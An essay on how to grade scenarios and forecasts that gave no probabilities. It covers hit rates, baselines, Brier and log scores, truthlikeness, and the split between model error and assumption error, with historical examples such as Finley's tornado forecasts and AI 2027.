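# Grading scenarios after the fact when they gave no probabilities

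## What a scenario without probabilities does and does not claim

A scenario is a connected account of how the future might unfold, given without a probability. Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, began planning with scenarios in the 1950s, and business strategists, climate scientists and AI researchers later used them too. Well-known examples include *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used a computer model to project population, industry and resources, and *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, which describes very fast AI progress.

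Such texts are hard to grade afterwards because readers can agree on what happened and still disagree about how good the forecast was. Suppose an author publishes a detailed story about the next ten years and half of it happens. Admirers can accurately list the half that came true and call the author prescient, while critics can just as accurately list the other half and call the story fiction. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes the same pattern in arguments about long-range forecasting in general. People who think it is feasible cite a few forecasts that look good in hindsight, and people who doubt it cite a few that failed badly. The disagreement can persist even when progress is measured more exactly. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was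 at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, later revised to about 75%, and a reader could still call that either a near miss or a refutation.

### Scenarios, forecasts and projections

Scholars have never settled what "scenario" means. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol 2018) argues that repeated attempts to clear up the confusion with another definition have not advanced the field. The confusion arose partly because the word changed meaning. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett 2009), Kahn meant a hypothetical sequence of events, much like a film synopsis. In the early 1970s Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Royal Dutch Shell changed the meaning to a future state of affairs, regardless of the steps leading to it. This matters to a grader because a sequence can be wrong about dates or order, while an end state can still come true by a route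 its author never imagined.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a scenario in its *Glossary* (2024) as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a coherent set of assumptions about driving forces such as technology and prices. The same entry adds that scenarios "are neither predictions nor forecasts".

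A scenario set is a group of alternative scenarios published together and meant to be read together, often to convey a range of uncertainty. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, ideally with a probability. A projection is a statement of what would happen if certain assumptions held, which they may never do.

The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* says that a projection becomes a forecast once somebody brands it "most likely". Someone other than the projection's author can easily do this. A modeller may label one run "business as usual", meaning only that it assumes no new policies, and a journalist may then report it as what scientists expect.

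### Why the usual score needs a probability

For forecasts with probabilities, graders have good tools. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a prediction and an outcome into a number that measures accuracy. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a meteorological journal in 1950. The grader writes 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, subtracts this outcome from the forecast probability, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all the forecasts. *A Brief on Brier Scores*, from the University of Virginia Library, has a convenient example. A forecaster gives a 75% chance of snow on one day and 92% on the next, and it snows on both:

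Squared errors: (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 and (0.92 − 1)² = 0.0064

Brier score: (0.0625 + 0.0064) ÷ 2 = 0.034

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. To compare two forecasters, the grader divides the first one's score by the second one's and subtracts the result from 1. This gives a "skill score", where 1 is perfect and 0 means no improvement. Compared with the forecaster who always answers 50%, the snow forecaster has a skill score of 1 − 0.034/0.25, or about 0.86.

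Now take a scenario with ten checkable claims, five of which came true. The outcomes are known, but the other half of the subtraction is missing, because the author never wrote down a probability. The score depends entirely on what the grader supposes the author believed:

| What the author might have believed | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All ten claims certain | 0.50 |
| Each claim 90% likely | 0.41 |
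| Each claim 50% likely | 0.25 |
| 80% for the five that happened, 20% for the five that did not | 0.04 |

The last row is plausible because storytellers do include details they think improbable. A story needs a particular country, company or month, and the most likely of six candidates may still have only a 20% chance. The same text, with the same five hits, could therefore come from an excellent forecaster or from one who does worse than a coin flip. As Muehlhauser points out, being right half the time means something different for a person who was 90% confident than for one who was 50% confident. Words like "likely" and "possibly" help little, since people use them for very different degrees of confidence.

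### What a miss means

Before looking for a substitute score, a grader has to know what kind of claim the author made, because a miss means different things for a best guess, a set of alternatives and a conditional projection.

Some authors offer a single story as their best guess. A miss on any one claim then counts against them, but the failure of the story as a whole counts for little. Suppose a story has ten independent steps, each 80% likely. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. An author with excellent judgment should expect eight of the steps to come true and the complete story to fail. A best guess about timing has a similar limitation. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed at predictive accuracy, yet 2027 was only their single most likely year for human-level AI, and their median dates were somewhat later.

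Wilson's team at General Electric wrote four alternative futures for the American consumer market of 1980, and Wack's team at Shell wrote two for the oil business up to 2000. At most one of Wilson's four could come true, and the other three were expected to fail. A set like this therefore has to be judged as a whole, and it fails when events fall outside its full range. The wider the range, the easier that test is to pass. The four pathways carried over from the IPCC's fifth assessment run from below 2°C of warming to above 4°C by the end of this century, so a result of 3°C would fall inside the range but would be little evidence of foresight. Real events also tend to mix elements of several scenarios, and the grader then has to decide whether a mixture counts as inside the range.

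A grader has to check a projection's assumptions before its result. Suppose a modeller assumes that population will grow by 1% a year and consumption per person by 2%, and so projects that total demand will grow by about 3%. If population stands still and demand grows by 2%, the projection is wrong but the reasoning is fine. If both assumptions hold and demand still grows by only 1%, the model is at fault. Donella Meadows and her colleagues claimed something close to this conditional status for the computer runs in *The Limits to Growth*, which they said were not exact predictions. The status is legitimate, but it also makes a wrong projection easy to excuse, since some assumption nearly always fails.

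### Why authors leave the numbers out

Most scenario writers omit probabilities on purpose. Schools of scenario planning disagree about whether to include them. Ramírez and Selin (2014) describe this split in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* and urge both sides to combine the two ideas. Climate scientists also disputed whether the IPCC's emissions scenarios should carry probabilities.

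The oldest reason for leaving out probabilities is exploration. Kahn wanted to convince the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes of a confrontation with the Soviet Union, and he didn't need probabilities to do that. Millett reports that later planners made a related argument, that managers will stop reading a scenario when they see a low probability beside it, even though the least likely scenario is sometimes the most threatening or the most profitable. Much scientific work is also conditional. An engineer can work out what four degrees of warming would do to a harbour wall without knowing how likely that much warming is. The emissions scenarios in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) are meant partly to trace how policy might alter emissions and to supply input for studies of the consequences.

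Another reason for leaving out probabilities is fear of false precision, because a figure such as 35% looks measured even when it is a hunch. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, summarize scenario planners' view as being that there are so many possible futures that one can speak only of how plausible each is. Shell's planners had a more technical version of this objection, which was that probabilities over a list of outcomes add up to 100% only if the list is complete, and nobody can list every way the next thirty years might go.

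Planners also worry about how numbers affect readers. Wack thought that statistical forecasts had made corporate strategists complacent, and a former colleague remembered him calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". Teams can usually agree that a story is plausible but rarely agree on its odds, so asking for odds may use up the meeting. In a controlled experiment, Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, found that a modified form of scenario planning could prompt people to consider surprising extremes. But that method was designed for the purpose, and the experiment does not show that adding a probability to an ordinary scenario would do any harm.

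### The complaint that such texts cannot be wrong

Millett himself favoured assigning probabilities, at least for organisations with the time and inclination to work with numbers. His main argument is that people judge likelihood anyway, and that executives given several supposedly equal scenarios tend to favour the ones that suit their company's culture and hopes. If they have to write down a probability, they must explain the judgment, and colleagues can criticise it. At Battelle, an American research organisation where Millett managed this work, teams broke a topic into as many as 24 factors, gave each factor two to four possible outcomes with starting probabilities, and had experts estimate how each outcome would make the others more or less likely. A computer program then adjusted the probabilities and sorted the combinations of outcomes into scenarios. Millett later sold similar services,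 and his case for the method rests on his own experience of more than 100 projects. That experience shows that the method is feasible, but not whether its probabilities were any good.

His argument that scenarios can contain hidden probability judgments is stronger. Planners who refuse to give probabilities often advise treating all the scenarios as equally likely, which is itself a probability judgment. If only one of four scenarios can happen, it means that each has at most a 25% chance. Likewise, an author who calls one scenario a best guess has ranked it above the others.

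A scenario without probabilities can still be wrong if its claims are specific enough to check. The harsher complaint that it can never be wrong, because its author can claim the hits as insight and dismiss the misses as illustrations, confuses vagueness with missing probabilities. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025) makes this charge in its title, but its target is the broader case that AI will destroy humanity, not scenarios as a form. Among the old forecasts that Muehlhauser collected, one from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can grade it, because nobody knows what accuracy counts as reliable, and adding "with 80% confidence" would not help. Another, from 1980, put world population at 6.35 billion in 2000, which can be checked even though it had no probability attached. Without the probability,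 though, a grader can't tell how heavily to penalize the author for an error.

Authors could write a scenario as a story and still give probabilities. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, proposes breaking each scenario into its drivers and early signs, turning the signs into precise questions, and having a crowd of forecasters assign probabilities to the answers as events proceed. Leaving out probabilities is easiest to defend when the reader's job is to prepare for several futures at once, and much harder when the author later asks for credit as a forecaster.

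### What a fair grade requires

Older texts cannot be rewritten, so the burden falls on the grader, and a fair grade has to meet four demands.

A grade should respect what the author claimed. Marking Wilson's four futures as four separate forecasts guarantees at least three failures, because at most one of them can come true. The same rule applies to authors, who cannot announce a best guess and then call it a thought experiment once it has gone wrong.

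The grade should also compare the scenario with a baseline, a simple rival prediction such as "the trend continues". Anyone can score hits by predicting the obvious, and a hard claim can be informative even if it misses. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure was about 370, so a strict grader would mark the forecast wrong. But the concentration was about 327 in 1972 and had been rising by roughly 0.9 a year since 1960. Extending that trend to 2000 gives about 352, which is off by about 18, while the forecast was off by about 10.

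Graders should fix their rules before they look at the outcomes. World population in 2000 was a little over 6.1 billion, so the 1980 projection was roughly 4% too high. That counts as a hit if the tolerance is 5% but a miss if it is 2%, so a grader who sets the tolerance after seeing the outcome is choosing the grade. The same problem arises when a grader waits until then to decide which sentences of a long story count as predictions.

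Finally, another competent grader should reach the same result. A 1964 forecast predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Early computer networks make this true if wide access means thousands of people, but it is false if it means billions. Precise wording reduces such disagreements but doesn't eliminate them. A 1967 forecast predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. The researchers who tried to check it for Muehlhauser found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over, and they had to guess.

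## Scoring rules that can be applied to a text without probabilities

A grader with a list of claims and their outcomes but no probabilities can still compute a score. The simplest score is the share of claims that came true. The grader can also compare that share with a baseline, give extra credit for hard claims, or supply the missing probabilities and use an ordinary scoring rule. These methods can rank the same two texts in opposite orders, as an invented example shows.

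Text A contains ten claims about the next decade. Informed people at the time would have given each claim a 90% chance, and eight come true. Text B also contains ten claims about the decade, but the same people would have given each a 20% chance, and four come true. Assume for now that the claims are independent, so that knowing the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of the others.

### Hit rate

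The hit rate is the number of claims that came true divided by the number checked.

Text A: 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

Text B: 4 ÷ 10 = 40%

The hit rate is easy to explain, and the grader doesn't have to guess what anyone believed. But every correct claim counts equally, so the hit rate favours authors who make safe claims. If A's author had added ten near-certain claims, the hit rate would probably have risen to 90% (18 out of 20) with no gain in foresight.

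The percentage of forecasts that prove correct can be a misleading score when the event is rare, as weather forecasters found in 1884. J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, made 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would form in a given district, and 96.6% of them were correct (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Two months after Finley published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley had foreseen tornadoes on 28 of the 51 occasions when they occurred, which was a real achievement, but his score depended far more on his 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson 2000) considers what would have happened if Finley had tossed a coin whenever he was about to forecast a tornado, and had kept the forecast only on heads. He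 would have caught about 14 tornadoes instead of 28, yet on Stephenson's figures the share of his forecasts that were correct would have risen to 97.4%.

Splitting claims can also raise a hit rate. If B's author had written one of the four successful claims as three overlapping ones (a war breaks out, oil exports fall, the oil price rises), B would have had six hits out of twelve, or 50%. Graders can do the same thing by accident. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner, Michelson and colleagues split sentences from published intelligence reports into separate events. A sentence in a 2007 American report said outside actors were unlikely to be a major driver of violence or stability in Iraq. It became two claims, and the raters judged one false and the other true. A sentence about Syria also became two claims, both true, so it earned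 twice the credit of a sentence with a single correct claim.

Imprecise predictions are more easily correct, as Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal point out, so a grader should measure precision as well as error. Selten's *Properties of a measure of predictive success* (1991) does this by taking the hit rate and subtracting the share of possible outcomes that the prediction allows. This works for a numerical range. Lehner and colleagues, however, found a sentence in a forecast for 2006 that had Iran "eventually backing down" over its nuclear programme. The method is much harder to apply to a sentence like that, because nobody can count the outcomes that would qualify.

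### Hits above a baseline

To avoid giving credit for easy claims, the grader can subtract the number of hits expected from a baseline. If the baseline is what contemporaries believed, that number is the sum of the probabilities they gave to the text's claims.

Text A: 8 hits − 9 expected = −1

Text B: 4 hits − 2 expected = +2

B now does better than A. Its author either knew something that contemporaries did not or was lucky. With so few claims, luck is a serious possibility. Even if contemporaries were exactly right about the odds, a text like B would get four or more hits about 12% of the time, and a text like A would get eight or fewer about 26% of the time.

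When texts differ in length or difficulty, a grader may prefer a skill score. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, give the general formula, which divides the improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have achieved. A scores (8 − 9) ÷ (10 − 9) = −1, and B scores (4 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.25. A's score is very sensitive to a single claim because the baseline was only one hit short of perfect. One more hit would have moved A from −1 to 0, but B only from 0.25 to 0.375. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen also warn that average scores on different sets of cases may not be comparable, which matters here because two scenarios almost never make the same claims.

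Finley's critics tried several ways to correct for chance. Finley forecast tornadoes 100 times, and tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so random forecasts would have caught about 100 × 51 ÷ 2,803, or 1.8. Gilbert subtracted these lucky hits and got a score of 0.216, where 1 is perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornado occasions that Finley caught (28 of 51) and subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado on which he forecast one (72 of 2,752), which gave 0.523. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, adds a measure on which Finley did 36% better than chance. Finley shows some skill on all three measures, and a forecaster who always says "no tornado" scores zero, but Finley's highest score is more than twice his lowest.

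Graders should therefore also fix the scoring formula before looking at the outcomes. Gneiting (2012), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that comparisons of even single-number forecasts can be badly misleading unless forecasters know in advance either the scoring formula or which figure to report, such as the mean of their probability distribution. Scenario authors rarely know either.

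The baseline is the weak point of this method, because contemporaries seldom wrote down their probabilities and the grader usually has to reconstruct them. If the grader sets the baseline for B's claims at 40% rather than 20%, the expected hits rise from two to four and B's advantage disappears. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome was more predictable than it was, pushes the grader toward a higher baseline for every claim that came true. Surveys, betting odds and rival forecasts from the time are better evidence for the baseline than memory.

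Vague claims cause a further problem, because the grader interprets each one twice, once to judge how likely it seemed and once to judge whether it happened. If a scenario predicted that video calls would be "widespread", a grader might take that to mean half of all households when setting the odds but only a tenth when checking the outcome. The scenario would then get credit for the harder prediction even if only the easier one came true.

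### Difficulty weighting

A difficulty weight gives extra credit for a correct claim that informed people thought unlikely when it was made. In a simple version, a correct claim earns 1 − p, where p is the probability people gave it at the time, and a wrong claim earns nothing.

Text A: 8 × 0.1 = 0.8

Text B: 4 × 0.8 = 3.2

This rewards surprising hits, but an author can exploit it by making many claims. Someone who knows nothing beyond the consensus can write a hundred claims with even odds, get about fifty right and collect 25 points. Dividing the score by the total weight of the claims removes that incentive, but it also returns A to 80% and B to 40%, because all the claims within each text have the same weight.

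The better fix is to subtract points for misses. If a hit earns 1 − p points and a miss loses p, an author with no special knowledge has an expected score of zero. A then scores 8 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.9 = −1, and B scores 4 × 0.8 − 6 × 0.2 = +2. Both scores equal the number of hits above the baseline, so this penalty makes difficulty weighting equivalent to that count.

A grader who wants to reward long shots more heavily can treat each claim as a one-unit bet at the contemporaries' odds, so that a miss loses 1 unit and a hit wins (1 − p) ÷ p. Under this rule, A loses 1.1 units and B wins 10. A single success on a 1% claim wins 99 units and can outweigh everything else in a text. If the grader had judged the same claim 2% likely, it would have won only 49, and few people can tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance years later.

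When many forecasters answer the same questions, a statistician can estimate the difficulty of the questions from their answers. An average Brier score depends partly on which events a forecaster chose, so *An IRT forecasting model* adapts a technique from educational testing to estimate each forecaster's skill and each event's difficulty together. ForecastBench, a public leaderboard for AI forecasting systems, also adjusts for difficulty. According to Epoch AI, it converts the adjusted Brier scores to a scale where 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the "Superforecasters" who serve as a human comparison answered one set of questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones, so any comparison is an extrapolation. Good Judgment is the company behind the Superforecasters and has an interest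 in the result, but the objection is reasonable. Adjusting for difficulty is even harder with an old scenario, because usually nobody else answered the same questions.

### Log score with an imputed probability

None of these methods accounts for how confident the author was. To include confidence, the grader has to impute a probability to the author for each claim and then apply a scoring rule.

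The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0. Confident errors lower the score severely. In an example from the *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong. The log score is also "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. A rule that used the probability itself as the score would not be proper. Under that rule, someone forecasting whether a fair die will show a six would average 0.80 by saying 5%, but only 0.72 by saying the true 17%.

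Metaculus (2022) compares forecasters with their contemporaries by taking the logarithm of the ratio between a forecaster's probability and the group's median probability. For a text, the score is log(q/p), where q is the imputed probability and p is the contemporaries' probability.

Each hit scores ln(q ÷ p)

Each miss scores ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

A text that only repeats the consensus scores 0, which is a respectable score because the consensus can be hard to beat. Metaculus calculated that a program copying the median forecast would have finished first in one of its tournaments.

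If the grader reads B's author as 80% confident in every claim, each hit scores ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39 and each miss scores ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) = −1.39. Four hits and six misses add up to about −2.8. If the grader reads the same author as 40% confident, a hit scores 0.69 and a miss −0.29, for a total of about +1.0.

| Confidence imputed to every claim | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −7.9 | 0 |
| 40% | −2.9 | +1.0 |
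| 60% | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| 80% | +0.4 | −2.8 |
| 90% | 0 | −6.5 |

A does better than B if the grader assumes both authors were 80% confident, but B does better if the grader assumes A's author was 90% confident and B's was 40% confident. B does better than contemporaries if the grader assumes its author's confidence was between 20% and about 63%, and worse if the grader assumes it was higher.

Each text scores highest when the grader assigns it a confidence equal to its own hit rate, which is 80% for A and 40% for B. If contemporaries considered all of a text's claims equally likely, as they did here, that highest score is never negative. A generous grader who counts the hits before assigning a confidence can therefore make any such text look at least as good as the consensus, and a hostile one can make almost any text look terrible.

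Lehner and colleagues devised a procedure that separates judging what a document implies from judging what happened. Several readers study the document and write down the probability it implies for each event, rather than their own estimate. Other people, who see neither the document nor those probabilities, decide what happened. The researchers tried this on fourteen documents, which together yielded 237 events. Nine of the documents came from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's and two from the US intelligence community.

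The readers agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But some consistently read more confidence into the documents than others, and the two who differed most averaged 71% and 62%. That difference would decide the result for Text B, which scores about +0.1 at 62% and −1.0 at 71%. The raters who judged outcomes agreed with one another 79% of the time. On whether Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, three readers imputed probabilities of 70%, 30% and 50%, and the two raters disagreed about whether it had happened.

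Readers who already know the outcome might bias the result. The readers imputed probabilities years afterwards for eleven of the documents, and near the start of the forecast period for the other three. The imputed probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 12 percentage points in the first group and 13 in the second. This is some evidence against a large hindsight effect, although the three documents all came from one company and covered a single year.

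Readers also have to keep their own opinions out of the probabilities they infer from a text. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, analysts gave their own probabilities before and after reading intelligence reports. When they changed their probabilities in the opposite direction to the one a report implied, they tended to be right. A reader who mixed their own judgment with the report's would credit the report with knowledge it didn't contain.

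Scores based on imputed probabilities need careful interpretation, even when the imputations are good. Lehner and colleagues found an average error of 0.36, which looks poor given that a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.50. They attribute this to the choice of topics. Writers skip the obvious and focus on things they think probable but uncertain, so even perfect judgment would produce large errors. Scenario writers choose their material in much the same way, which is a reason to compare a scenario with contemporaries on the same claims rather than with a weather forecaster's usual score.

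Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, caution more generally that a rule which rewards honesty does not necessarily reward quality. They imagine two experts who each make 1,000 rain forecasts using the same spread of probabilities. The first expert's probabilities match the frequencies of rain exactly. The second expert's are far off, because it rains on 1% of the days given anything from 5% to 45% and on 99% of the days given 55% or more. Yet the second expert gets the better log score, −0.32 against −0.50, because those forecasts separate wet days from dry ones so well. A high score on imputed probabilities therefore does not prove that the author's confidence was well judged. The rule's main virtue, its incentive for honesty, also has no effect when the author never stated a probability.

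Splitting claims distorts this method even more than it distorts the hit rate. Splitting one of B's hits into three raises the score at 40% confidence from 1.0 to 2.4, although it adds no new evidence about the author.

### Did the whole story happen?

Critics sometimes judge a scenario by whether the whole story came true, instead of grading each claim. This test is unfair to any detailed text. The ten-step story considered earlier had only an 11% chance of happening in full. For twenty independent claims at 80% each, the chance falls to about 1%, even though the author should expect sixteen of them to come true. To have an even chance of getting all twenty right, the author would need to be nearly 97% sure of each one. The test also penalises detail, because adding a claim can only lower the chance that everything happens, even though readers often find a detailed story more believable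 than a bare one.

The claims in a real story are linked, which changes the chance that all of them come true. Suppose all twenty depend on whether the economy booms, which has a 75% chance. Each claim is 95% likely in a boom and 35% likely otherwise. Each still has an 80% chance overall, because 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. But the chance that all twenty come true is about 0.75 × 0.95²⁰, or 27%, compared with 1% if the claims were independent.

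The same links make the hit rate much less informative. The author can expect nineteen hits if the boom comes and only seven if it doesn't. If the claims were independent, seven or fewer hits out of twenty would be almost conclusive evidence that 80% was too high, since a correct 80% would produce such a result only about once in 65,000 times. Because the claims are linked, a result around seven is expected whenever the boom doesn't come, which has a 25% chance. Statisticians convert linked observations into an equivalent number of independent ones, and by the usual formula these twenty claims are equivalent to about two. A grader who treats them as twenty separate tests will be far too sure of the verdict, whether it is good or bad.

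Claims can also form a chain, where each step is possible only if the previous one happened. In a chain of twenty steps, if each has an 80% chance once the previous step has happened, the last has only a 1% chance of happening. The author should then expect about four hits, rather than the sixteen expected if the steps were independent. So before grading such a story, the grader has to decide whether a confident tone about the later steps means "this will probably happen" or "this will probably happen if we get that far".

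Graders can reduce the problem of correlated claims by giving each group of claims that share a cause a single vote, or by giving correlated claims less weight. Metaculus typically lowers the weight of tournament questions that are highly correlated with others. For a scenario, graders also have to judge in advance which claims share a cause.

### How one false story can be closer to the truth than another

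If nearly every detailed scenario is false as a whole, a grader needs a way to judge one false story better than another. Philosophers call a claim's closeness to the truth its "truthlikeness". *Supplement to Truthlikeness* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) distinguishes this similarity to the truth from probability, which it describes as seeming true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example that, since the solar system has eight planets, the claim that it has nine is false but much closer to the truth than the claim that it has nine billion. *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* (Mărginean, 2026) treats truthlikeness and Brier-style scoring as the two main ways of evaluating someone's accuracy, and only truthlikeness can be used without probabilities.

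Karl Popper proposed the first definition of closeness to the truth in the early 1960s. Under it, one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences and no more false ones, or fewer false consequences and no fewer true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that under this definition no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory.

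Adding a correct claim to a forecast that contains an error can also add a false consequence, and removing one of its errors can also remove a true consequence. Suppose that tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy, and a forecaster says only that it will be cold. If the forecaster adds the correct claim "rainy", the forecast now also implies "cold and rainy", which is false and did not follow before. Now suppose the forecast was "cold and dry" and the forecaster drops "dry". This removes a false consequence, but the longer forecast also implied "if it is cold, it is dry", which counts as true in standard logic because it isn't cold. The shorter forecast no longer implies this.

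Popper was tempted to compare theories by their true consequences alone, much as a text's admirers list its hits and ignore its misses. This has the absurd result that, among false theories, the one that says more always ranks as closer to the truth. For example, "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" ranks above "there are nine planets".

Tichý's alternative was to count errors on a fixed list of basic features. Three weather features give eight possible kinds of day, and each one's distance from the truth is the number of features it gets wrong. If the day was hot, rainy and windy, "cold, rainy and windy" is at distance 1 and "cold, dry and still" is at distance 3. When a forecast leaves something open, the grader averages the distances of the days it allows, so "hot and rainy" scores 0.5 because it allows a windy day at distance 0 and a still one at distance 1. Graham Oddie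 later defended and extended this averaging approach. Lower scores are better, so the false but informative "hot, rainy and still", which scores 1, ranks above the uninformative truth "either hot or not hot", which scores 1.5.

Averaging can also reward vagueness. "Hot or dry" and "hot, dry or windy" are both true, but the second, which is vaguer, scores slightly better. Ilkka Niiniluoto's measure avoids this by penalizing vagueness. It adds up the distances of all the days that a forecast allows, then averages that sum with the distance of the nearest one. "Hot and rainy" still scores 0.5, but "hot" alone gets a worse 2. However, the measure also produces an odd result, in which "cold, dry and still", which is wrong about everything, scores 3 and beats "cold and dry", which scores 3.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed principle for deciding which measure is right.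 The choice matters to a grader because a hit rate ignores whatever an author left out, so a text whose only claim is correct scores 100%.

### Cutting a story into claims

Miller raised an objection that affects every method that counts errors. He defined two new weather words. A day is "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or neither. Anyone who knows whether a day is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is hot, rainy and windy, and the reverse, so the two vocabularies can describe exactly the same days. The true day is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. But the error counts change:

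| Forecast | Errors counted in hot, rainy, windy | Errors counted in hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

With this change of vocabulary, the forecast that scored best now scores worst. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer the ordinary words, because one can define "rainy" in terms of "hot" and "Minnesotan" just as easily as one can define "Minnesotan" in terms of "hot" and "rainy".

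Some defenders of error counting reply that certain features are more real than others, so that "rainy" names a real property and "Minnesotan" an artificial one. Tichý himself replied that the two vocabularies don't express the same claims, because each has its own structure of which possibilities lie next to each other. Neither reply helps a grader much, because the first requires knowing which features are real and the second seems to leave people who use different vocabularies with no common standard.

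The problem matters in practice because it arises with ordinary words as well as invented ones. Two scenarios about a race to build a base on the Moon can serve as an example. In the first, the leading country succeeds in 2030 and its rival in 2032. In the second, the leader succeeds in 2030 and the rival in 2035. The real dates turn out to be 2033 and 2035. A grader who lists the two dates as the claims gives the first scenario no hits and the second scenario one. A grader who lists the leader's date and the length of its lead gives the first scenario one hit, for the two-year lead, and the second none. Both lists are natural, and they contain the same information.

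Partial credit for near misses would soften the reversal, but the grader would still have to decide whether to measure errors in the dates or in the lead. The grader can sensibly base that choice on what readers wanted to know. Someone budgeting for a Moon programme needs the dates, while someone worried about how long one country will be alone on the Moon needs the lead. A grader who can't tell which matters more can score both lists and publish both results.

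## Telling wrong assumptions from wrong reasoning

A projection can look accurate even when its assumptions failed and its model was faulty, because the two errors can cancel. Suppose a modeller projects that a town will have 100 hospital admissions for flu if half its residents take the vaccine. Only 40% take it, and the hospital records 95 admissions, so the projection looks accurate. But suppose there would have been only 80 admissions if half the town had taken the vaccine. The model then overestimated admissions at that vaccination rate by 20, but lower vaccination added 15 admissions, so the projection was only 5 too high.

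Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, give the general formula. Model error is the projection minus what would have happened under the stated assumptions. Assumption error is what would have happened under those assumptions minus what did happen. The visible miss is the sum of the two:

Projection − outcome = model error + assumption error

100 − 95 = (100 − 80) + (80 − 95)

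5 = 20 − 15

Because errors with opposite signs cancel, Howerton and Lessler also define a "total error", the sum of their absolute values. Here it is 35, seven times the net error.

They argue that model error matters most, because people use projections to choose between courses of action. An official deciding whether to pay for a vaccination campaign compares the projection for high vaccination with the one for low vaccination. If the model is wrong about either case, the comparison is misleading whatever happens later. But model error is hard to measure, because nobody can observe whether there would have been 80 admissions if half the town had taken the vaccine. Rerunning the model with the true figure of 40% only partly solves the problem, because two models with the same error at 40% can have very different errors at 50%.

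### Estimating what would have happened

Howerton and Lessler compare three methods. The simplest is to grade only the scenarios that came close to reality and attribute any remaining error to the model. In the flu example, a grader who accepts 40% as close to 50% will record a model error of 5 instead of 20, while a stricter grader will have no scenarios to grade.

Another method is to model the errors across many places. The modellers rerun their model for each town using its actual vaccination rate, and the grader subtracts the actual outcome from the result. The grader then fits a curve to the errors by vaccination rate and reads off the error at 50% vaccination. The modellers must rerun the model honestly, without using anything they have learned since, but they have an incentive to improve the result.

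A grader can instead estimate the missing outcome by fitting a curve to actual admissions and vaccination rates in many towns and reading off the admissions expected at 50%. This avoids rerunning a model, but the grader has to allow for other differences between towns. If the towns with high vaccination also have older residents, for example, the curve will understate what vaccination achieves. A simple curve may also miss herd immunity, which makes the effect of extra vaccination vary with the vaccination rate.

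Howerton and Lessler tested all three methods on simulated epidemics, where they could calculate the missing outcomes exactly. They created 50 places with true vaccination rates between 30% and 50%, and the disease spread at a different speed in each. Models with inaccurate estimates of that speed then projected the size of the epidemic in every place at 30% and at 50% vaccination.

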